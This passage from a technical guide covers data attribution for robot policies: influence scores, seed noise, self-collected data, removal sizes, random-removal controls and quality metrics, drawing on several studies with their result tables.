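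An engineer can measure the effect of the seed by training two or three policies on the same data with different seeds, running each one under the shift and comparing the rankings. If rankings from different seeds agree much less than rankings from two halves of one policy's rollouts, with the same number of rollouts behind each ranking, training randomness is the main problem, and more rollouts of the same policy won't fix it. Averaging the scores over the seeds reduces this noise. Comparing late checkpoints from one training run takes less compute, but the checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training, so their rankings will agree more than rankings from separate runs.

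### A different evaluation set

As the box example showed, changing the test conditions can reverse the ranking even without noise. Researchers have studied this sensitivity mostly in language models, where they can use thousands of test prompts.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored 200 fine-tuning examples by their effect on when a language model refuses a request. They first fitted a linear model that predicts refusal from 75 features of the language model's internal activity. They then estimated how one training step on each example would change the linear model's weights.

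The scores from two evaluation sets that contained only harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.862 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. Some of this agreement was inevitable because the two sets had many prompts in common. When half the prompts were harmless, the correlation with scores from the harmful-only sets fell to between 0.627 and 0.721.

The rankings were also much less stable with samples of 2,000 prompts than with the full harmful-only sets, which contained about 4,000 and 5,300. Half the training examples showed refusals of harmful requests and half showed helpful answers to harmless ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations across samples, so even its sign was unreliable. The linear model classified only 64% to 70% of test prompts correctly, so some of this instability may come from the method rather than from attribution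 in general.

Shifts also affect how well faster approximations work. In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues trace a general trait such as sycophancy, rather than one particular output, to training data by using a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the trait. Simple approximations, which only measure how strongly each training example activates that direction, ran more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods. They did about as well when the training and test material were similar, but deteriorated more than the gradient-based methods when the two differed substantially. For robots, this is a mild argument against replacing influence scores with a quick measure of how similar a demonstration looks to a failed run.

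In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues used small language models to test whether influence functions give high scores to the right training examples. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. By comparing the two models, they selected test cases that the first had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions would identify the sentences.

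Sentences with the relevant property usually scored higher than the rest, but the top of each ranking was less reliable. With the best method for each property, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right construction when it was easy ("there are few cars"), but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was 35% with one body of text and 26% with another. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", and may have influenced the model. But a plain keyword search found the reflexives every time.

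In the study, the method that left out the inverse Hessian was consistently the weakest. QoQ, which scores robot demonstrations against a validation set, also leaves it out. For two of the four grammatical constructions, the scores were useful only when the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence. Counting failed robot rollouts as −1 makes a similar contrast, which is a reason to keep those rollouts when they are available.

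These results only partly carry over to action policies. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed and searched through millions of sentences, whereas a robot dataset may have 120 demonstrations, each with hundreds of steps over which errors can average out. But language researchers can compute their test quantity exactly, while a robot's return is estimated from a small number of runs, and diffusion policies add the surrogate's error. A hidden shift also differs from a change of topic because the robot's first images and actions are the same as before, so at first only the returns differ between conditions. The finding most likely to carry over is that averages over groups are more trustworthy than individual scores. For example, a higher average score for lifts than for slides is better evidence than a list of the ten highest-scoring demonstrations.

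To check whether scores differ between two conditions because of the conditions or because of noise, an engineer can split the runs from each condition into equal halves and correlate the scores between halves. If halves from the same condition correlate at 0.8 and halves from different conditions at 0.2, different data matters in each condition. If both correlations are near 0.2, there are too few runs to tell.

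The engineer can also adapt the design of Sindlinger and colleagues by adding a few deliberately bad demonstrations to the training set, such as ones that release the box too early. After training on the enlarged set, the engineer checks that the bad demonstrations rank near the bottom. This test requires an extra training run, and a pass shows only that the scores detect that kind of fault.

### Policies that gather their own training data

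In the cases so far, removing one demonstration leaves the others unchanged. But when a robot learns from its own attempts, removing one attempt also changes the later ones, because each attempt changes the policy and the policy determines what the robot tries next.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, studied this in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO works in rounds. The current policy collects a batch of records, the algorithm updates the policy on that batch, and the new policy collects the next one. To avoid following effects through all later rounds, they score each record only by its effect within its own round. The score measures how well the record's gradient aligns with the gradient of

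$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where the average is over the current batch and $\hat A$, the *advantage*, estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Like performance influence, the score rewards a record that makes good actions more likely or bad ones less likely.

The most harmful records typically had wrong advantage estimates. In one simple grid world, many of them credited a poor action or penalised a good one. Across several simulated environments, dropping harmful records in every round matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random did worse than dropping none. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice, probably because the effects of records don't simply add up. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that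 their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because the scores leave out a record's effects on later data.

Those missing effects can reverse the sign of a record's influence. Suppose a robot is learning to tuck the box with the displaced weight, and it slides the box 73% of the time and lifts it otherwise. A success raises the log-odds of repeating that strategy by 0.2, and a failure lowers them by 5. The robot slides the box once and succeeds by luck, but every later slide fails and every lift succeeds. The table shows how often the robot will succeed after one more attempt, depending on whether it learned from the lucky slide.

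| | Learned from the lucky slide | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next attempt is a slide | 77% | 73% |
| Success rate afterwards, if it slides | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Success rate afterwards, if it lifts | 26.9% | 31.0% |
| Average success rate afterwards | 81.4% | 80.1% |

On average, the robot does better with the lucky slide, because it makes another slide more likely and the robot learns to lift when that second slide fails. Holding the next attempt fixed makes the lucky slide look harmful, because the robot then does better without it in both cases.

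Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes *replay*, which calculates the effect of a change with later data held fixed, from an *intervention*, in which the changed learner collects new data. The two effects differ by a term for how the change alters the probabilities of later records. Rege proves that replay can give the wrong sign, and that in general the effect of the intervention cannot be recovered even from the replay results for every possible sequence of later records.

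There are two exceptions. If the learner affects its future data only through its choice of actions, and the engineer knows the probability of each action, the recorded data can suffice. The engineer reweights each recorded sequence by how much more or less likely the changed policy would have been to produce it. Replay is also a good approximation when the learning rate is small and the policy keeps trying all its options, since the gap then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Neither exception applies to a policy that always slides, because it never tries lifting and so there are no recorded lifts to reweight.

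Between these extremes, an engineer can let a change affect the data for a limited number of rounds and then hold the process that generates later data fixed. Rege derives a bound on the error this causes. The bound helps interpret scores for recent data, like those of Hu and colleagues, which approximate the full effect well if a record's influence on later data fades quickly.

The problem doesn't arise when a policy is trained only on a fixed set of demonstrations, but it does once an engineer adds the policy's own runs to the training data and repeats the process. One warning sign is that filtering improves the policy in the current round but leaves it worse several rounds later. In simulation, the engineer can test for this by saving the learner's state and continuing training from it several times with the suspect records and several times without them, letting each copy gather its own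 data. If the copies trained without the records end up worse even though replay predicted an improvement, the records were useful because of the data they led the policy to collect.

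## Retraining on the chosen data and checking the gain

Even if the ranking is stable, removing the low-ranked demonstrations may not make the robot succeed more often. To find out, the engineer has to choose how many to remove, retrain without them, and compare the new policies with policies trained after removing the same number at random. The engineer then tests the policies in more than one set of conditions and examines the removed demonstrations.

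### How much to remove

Agia and colleagues leave open how to choose $k$, the number of demonstrations to remove. Their results on three simulated robomimic tasks suggest that no fixed share would suit every dataset. On Transport, the two-armed hammer task, filtering helped a lot. The variant that adds a quality score beat the published diffusion policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations and a tenth of the parameters. On Lift, the base policy already succeeded every time, and about 15% of the data was enough to match that. On Square, the nut task, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate.

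Low-quality recordings can still be useful. When Agia and colleagues filtered by the datasets' own quality labels, success rates fell on two of the three tasks. They suggest that curation helps most on tasks that require precision, where a policy is more sensitive to clumsy examples.

Xu and colleagues tried five removal sizes on RoboTwin 2.0, the simulated benchmark behind their 50-task results. They ranked the demonstrations with $\pi_0$ and used the same subsets to train $\pi_{0.5}$. The table gives average success:

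| Share removed | $\pi_0$, ordinary scenes | $\pi_0$, randomised scenes | $\pi_{0.5}$, ordinary scenes | $\pi_{0.5}$, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42% | 15.44% | 57.00% | 25.68% |
| 10% | 44.70% | 17.72% | 67.30% | 37.77% |
| 25% | 42.00% | 14.84% | 64.16% | 37.16% |
| 50% | 43.36% | 17.30% | 63.28% | 34.23% |
| 75% | 35.38% | 12.40% | 53.92% | 26.74% |
| 90% | 23.94% | 9.70% | 37.86% | 16.80% |

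Removing 10% of the data gave the best result in every column, but the gains for $\pi_0$ are uncertain. Its success rate falls when the share removed goes from 10% to 25% and rises again at 50%, by up to three points each way. These swings are as large as the gains, and they are probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for the true effect to fall and then rise.

The right share of data to remove also depends on how much of it is redundant. Filtering made little difference with 150 demonstrations of three tasks. But with 1,650 demonstrations of the same tasks, recorded in both ordinary and randomised scenes, removing half raised success from 36.3% to 48.3% in ordinary scenes and from 37.0% to 42.3% in randomised ones. In single-task tests, Xu and colleagues improved performance on all four tasks by removing 10% of the data, but performance on a handover task fell as they removed more.

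Starting by removing 10% is cautious but may be too little to change a policy's strategy. Removing 12 slides from the 120 box demonstrations leaves 68 slides and 40 lifts, and a policy that has settled on the majority strategy would probably keep sliding. If the sorted scores fall into two clearly separated groups, the gap between them is a natural place to cut. Otherwise the engineer can try 10%, 25% and 50%.

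### Why a prediction can't replace retraining

Each of those sizes takes a training run. Predicting which dataset will be best, and training only on that one, would take fewer runs. In *From Association to Decision Value*, Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They built 136 sets of demonstrations in which a simulated four-legged robot walks to a named object, and trained policies on each set. They then tried to predict how often a policy would make the right first turn for both of two possible goals.

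Their basic predictor used the demonstrator's accuracy and the variety of its instructions and actions. An extended version added a diagnostic, how often the demonstrator changed its first move when only the goal changed. They fitted both on 56 sets and used each to pick the best 16 of the other 80.

| | Basic predictor | With the diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 0.110 | 0.096 |
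| Rank correlation with the actual results | 0.589 | 0.490 |
| Average correctness of policies trained on the 16 chosen sets | 83.8% | 81.1% |

The diagnostic made the predictions more accurate but the choices worse. The same happened when the researchers changed the scene's layout and lighting. Chance may explain part of these differences, but more accurate predictions can easily lead to a worse choice. Suppose three datasets would give success rates of 40%, 80% and 84%. Predictions of 42%, 83% and 81% are off by less than three points on average, but they rank the second dataset above the third. Predictions of 60%, 61% and 62% rank all three datasets correctly, even though they are off by about 20 points on average.

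Training one policy on each set was a better guide than either predictor. Serikbayev and colleagues chose 16 sets by the results of one training seed, and policies trained on those sets with a second seed averaged 87.4%. A smaller model from a related family also ranked the sets well, but it took slightly longer to train than the main model. The study covers one simulator and one kind of demonstrator, and its diagnostic is not an influence score. Still, an influence method that accurately predicts changes in return could fail in the same way, so the engineer should judge it by the policies trained on the data it selects.

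### Several seeds and a random control

In their robomimic experiments, Agia and colleagues trained with three seeds and measured success over 500 rollouts, 50 for each of the last ten checkpoints. On the real robot arm, they tested only the last checkpoint, in 25 runs. The simulation protocol is the better one to follow, because a single retrained policy may do well by chance.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much success rates vary between them. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points and the engineer trains three policies on each of two datasets, the average success rates have to differ by about 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten policies per dataset, a difference of about 9 points is enough. If the standard deviation is only three points, three seeds per dataset are enough to detect a difference of about 7 points.

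The engineer also has to decide what to hold constant in training when the dataset shrinks. Agia and colleagues kept the number of passes through the data constant on robomimic, so a smaller dataset meant fewer updates. Xu and colleagues kept the number of updates constant at 50,000, so training repeated a smaller dataset more times. Either choice could change the success rate, regardless of which demonstrations remain.

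Removing the same number of demonstrations at random controls for this, because it changes the amount of data and the training schedule in the same way. Each seed should get its own random subset, since a single random draw might happen to remove most of the lifts. Random removal barely helped on the bookshelf, which showed that the choice of demonstrations mattered there.

Xu and colleagues removed a third of the demonstrations for six real-robot tasks, either at random or by influence score, and ran 150 trials per method. Success was 60.0% with all the data, 50.0% after random removal and 68.0% after removal by influence. The 18-point gain over random removal is good evidence that the scores are informative. The 8-point gain over the full dataset is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. In simulation, random removal also helped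 somewhat, so the gains over full data in the RoboTwin table overstate the scores' benefit.

Random choice is harder to beat than it sounds. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, compared several methods of choosing old demonstrations to add to a few demonstrations of a new task. The methods included QoQ and DataMIL, which attribute a policy's fit to held-out demonstrations, and PICKER, a method of their own. They used three simulated benchmarks and two small pretrained policies, Octo-Small and SmolVLA. The table gives the average success rate and its standard deviation over seeds:

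| Benchmark and policy | Random | QoQ | DataMIL | PICKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100, Octo-Small | 30.9 ± 0.8% | 29.8 ± 2.9% | 30.8 ± 0.9% | 35.3 ± 1.7% |
| LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | 27.9 ± 5.0% | 27.6 ± 2.6% | 29.1 ± 8.6% | 32.9 ± 2.7% |
| LIBERO-X, Octo-Small | 12.6 ± 1.5% | 11.9 ± 1.3% | 11.9 ± 1.2% | 18.0 ± 0.8% |
| LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | 15.7 ± 4.1% | 18.5 ± 2.7% | 16.8 ± 2.2% | 24.1 ± 3.5% |
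| RoboCasa365, Octo-Small | 18.6 ± 0.9% | 19.0 ± 1.0% | 18.2 ± 0.4% | 19.5 ± 0.9% |

QoQ and DataMIL each did worse than random choice in three of the five settings, and all ten differences from random choice are within the spread between seeds. The comparison should have suited them, because their held-out demonstrations came from the tasks used in the final test. But Jeong and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods to their set-up, which may have made those methods perform worse. They did not test CUPID or Demo-SCORE, so the results don't show how scores based on rollouts would compare.

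Some of the trouble may come from unstable selections. Two runs of an attribution method with different seeds had only 40% to 55% of their combined selected demonstrations in common, compared with 90% for two runs of PICKER.

An engineer who adds data needs a further control, a policy trained without the added data. On LIBERO-X, Octo-Small succeeded 16.9% of the time when trained only on demonstrations of the new tasks. Adding a random selection of old demonstrations lowered this to 12.6%, and adding all of them lowered it to 12.1%. A method could therefore beat random selection there and still produce a worse policy than adding no data.

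For a policy that takes 15 hours to fine-tune, as $\pi_0$ did on the box data, a reasonable plan is nine training runs. The first three each test a different removal size. Three more use the best size with new seeds, and the last three remove the same amount of data at random. The comparison with random removal should leave out the best policy from the first three runs, because its result was probably partly luck. The nine runs take 135 hours, or a little under six days.

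### Three sets of test conditions

The engineer should test, in new runs, the base policy and all six policies from the final comparison under nominal conditions, the shift used for scoring, and a related shift kept out of the scoring. For the box, the held-back shift could be a weight in a different corner or a heavier weight.

| Scored shift | Held-back shift | Nominal conditions | Likely explanation |
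|---|---|---|---|
| Better than random removal | Better | Unchanged | The data now favour a strategy that is robust to this kind of shift |
| Better | Unchanged | Unchanged | The gain is specific to the shift behind the scores |
| Better | Better | Worse | The new strategy has a cost, so the choice depends on how common the shift is |
| No better | Any | Any | The scores added nothing to the effect of a smaller dataset |

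The published experiments do not show whether the gains transfer to a shift that played no part in the scoring. The box experiment had no held-back shift. Xu and colleagues tested in both ordinary and randomised scenes, but they do not state which kind they used for the scoring runs. All the RoboTwin demonstrations came from ordinary scenes. If the scoring runs did too, the gains in randomised scenes would be evidence of such transfer. If the scoring runs took place in randomised scenes, those gains would only show improvement on the shift used to choose the data.

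Small losses under nominal conditions are hard to detect. In the version of the box example where lifting an ordinary box succeeds 85% of the time, removing every slide lowers nominal success from 91.7% to 85%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 350 runs of each policy. Testing six policies 25 times in each of the three conditions already takes 450 runs, or 15 hours at two minutes per run. On a real arm, the engineer can usually rule out only a large nominal loss and has to look for smaller ones in simulation.

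### Finding out what the removal took away

A higher average can hide large losses. After Xu and colleagues removed 10% of the RoboTwin demonstrations, $\pi_0$ improved on 25 tasks in ordinary scenes and got worse on 24. These are some of the larger changes:

| Task | Ordinary scenes, all data | Ordinary scenes, 10% removed | Randomised scenes, all data | Randomised scenes, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
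| Place a shoe | 43% | 65% | 18% | 33% |
| Place an object on a stand | 41% | 57% | 7% | 27% |
| Open a microwave | 60% | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| Pick up two bottles | 79% | 62% | 7% | 18% |
| Stack two blocks | 37% | 26% | 5% | 3% |
| Put bread in a basket | 38% | 37% | 31% | 18% |

Some of these changes are noise. Nearly all the published rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 runs per task. With that many runs, chance alone could easily produce a ten-point difference. But drops of 17 and 19 points are large enough to investigate if the robot needs to pick up bottles or open microwaves. Xu and colleagues think filtering helps on tasks with a lot of redundant data but hurts on precise or long tasks when it removes essential examples.

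The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ show why the engineer should look at the baseline in the same detail. Trained on all the data, it rang a bell in 85% of randomised scenes but only 6% of ordinary ones, although every demonstration came from an ordinary scene. After filtering, it succeeded in 91% of ordinary scenes. The bell task and three others (hitting a block with a hammer, opening a laptop and pressing an alarm clock) account for over 60% of the average gain in ordinary scenes. Bad demonstrations or a bad baseline training run could explain this equally well, and training with another seed would help to distinguish them. The gain in randomised scenes is spread over more tasks.

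When the dataset covers a single task, the engineer can make the same comparison by strategy. The engineer watches the removed recordings, notes the strategy in each, and counts how many recordings of each strategy remain. This takes an hour or two for a few dozen short videos, and the engineer only has to name strategies visible in them. If almost no recordings of a strategy remain, the engineer should test that strategy separately. For example, if the recordings of sliding a box are gone, the engineer should test the policy on a box that is too heavy to lift.

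Watching the new policy's rollouts matters as much. If the box policy now succeeds by lifting, the result fits the reason for removing the sliding examples. If it succeeds more often but still slides the box, the gain came from something else, perhaps cleaner sliding, and may disappear when the weight moves a little further.

### When a method without attribution is the better buy

Quality metrics need far fewer resources because they use only the recordings. Bedi (2026) tested seven of them in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, spoiling 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place task in known ways. Every policy trained on exactly 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data could not affect the comparison.

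In one experiment, Bedi added shaky movements and detours to some recordings and cut others short. The best detector, which looks for unusual combinations of action statistics, raised the policy's success from 55.3% to 71.3%, almost the 72.0% of a policy trained only on clean data. In the other experiment, the spoiled demonstrations opened the gripper too early and dropped the object:

| Way of choosing the data | Chance of ranking a clean demonstration above a spoiled one | Success after training |
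|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7% |
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | 86% | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average path | 76% | 37.3% |
| No curation | – | 36.0% |
| Unusual action statistics | 54% | 35.3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 24% | 27.3% |

The two metrics that use the robot's path both detected the early release fairly well, but only one clearly improved the policy. Detecting bad demonstrations is therefore not enough to show that a metric works, and the engineer still has to retrain. Smoothness ranked most of the spoiled demonstrations above the clean ones, much as DemInf scored the smooth slides higher in the box task. The exact figures may not hold in other settings, because Bedi used three seeds and a very simple simulator, and chose the two kinds of defect partly because one shows up in the actions and the other only in the path.

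A quality metric is the better choice when the engineer suspects faulty recordings and has little robot time. It can't help with the box, because none of the recordings are faulty.

For changes that are visible but irrelevant to the task, another option is to create new training data. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, re-rendered scenes from existing demonstrations with different lighting, backgrounds or stray objects. The correct actions stayed the same, so any change in the policy's action was a sign of trouble. They measured this *action drift* as

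$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\big\lVert N(a_t^{\text{altered}})-N(a_t^{\text{clean}})\big\rVert_2,$$

where $a_t^{\text{clean}}$ and $a_t^{\text{altered}}$ are the policy's actions for the two versions of the image at step $t$, $\mathcal T$ is the set of sampled steps, and $N$ puts the different parts of an action on a common scale. Across visual changes, drift had rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with the failure rate on two simulated tasks, and computing it takes no rollouts.

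They then fine-tuned the policies on a few altered examples paired with the original actions. The table gives average success over 22 visual changes:

| Examples added | Passing a cube between two arms | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Random (20 and 30 examples) | 56% | 60% |
| Largest drift (same number) | 74% | 63% |
| Large and varied drift (same number) | 96% | 76% |
| Random, with a much larger number | 100% | 89% |

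Choosing examples that disturbed the policy in different ways worked better than choosing those with the largest drift, which were often redundant. Success in unaltered scenes stayed at 97% and 90%. But large random sets did best, including on visual changes that D'urso and colleagues had excluded from the selection. If software can easily render hundreds of altered images, adding them at random is simpler and probably better. Selection by drift is worthwhile when each example takes a lot of work to produce, such as when someone has to rearrange a real scene.

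This approach would suit the bookshelf task well because the correct pull doesn't depend on the background. An engineer could recolour the backgrounds of existing recordings and even produce the missing case of a book standing alone against a dark one. The approach would not suit the box task, because moving the weight leaves the first image unchanged and drift there is zero. Pairing new images with the old actions would also only teach the robot to slide again.

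PICKER suits an engineer who has a few new demonstrations of the behaviour needed in deployment and a large pool of older ones. It runs the pretrained policy on every recording and compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's. An older demonstration scores well if the policy represents its situations much like those in the new demonstrations and makes errors in the same direction. Choosing data for ten LIBERO-100 tasks took about two minutes per task, compared with 13 for QoQ and 505 for DataMIL. PICKER's advantage was clearest when it chose few demonstrations. With 50 per task, it beat random choice by 4.8 points, but with 250 or more it did slightly worse than a method that looks for similar recordings. A handful of lifts recorded with the weight displaced might be enough for PICKER to find the others in the pool, though nobody has tested it on a hidden shift.

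If the data contain two obvious strategies, labelling them and retraining on each is still the simplest choice. Attribution from rollouts is the better choice when the recordings are sound, the shift does not show in the camera images, and nobody knows which differences between the demonstrations matter. It also requires that the engineer can run the robot under the shift, and that some of those runs succeed or there is other evidence that an alternative strategy works.
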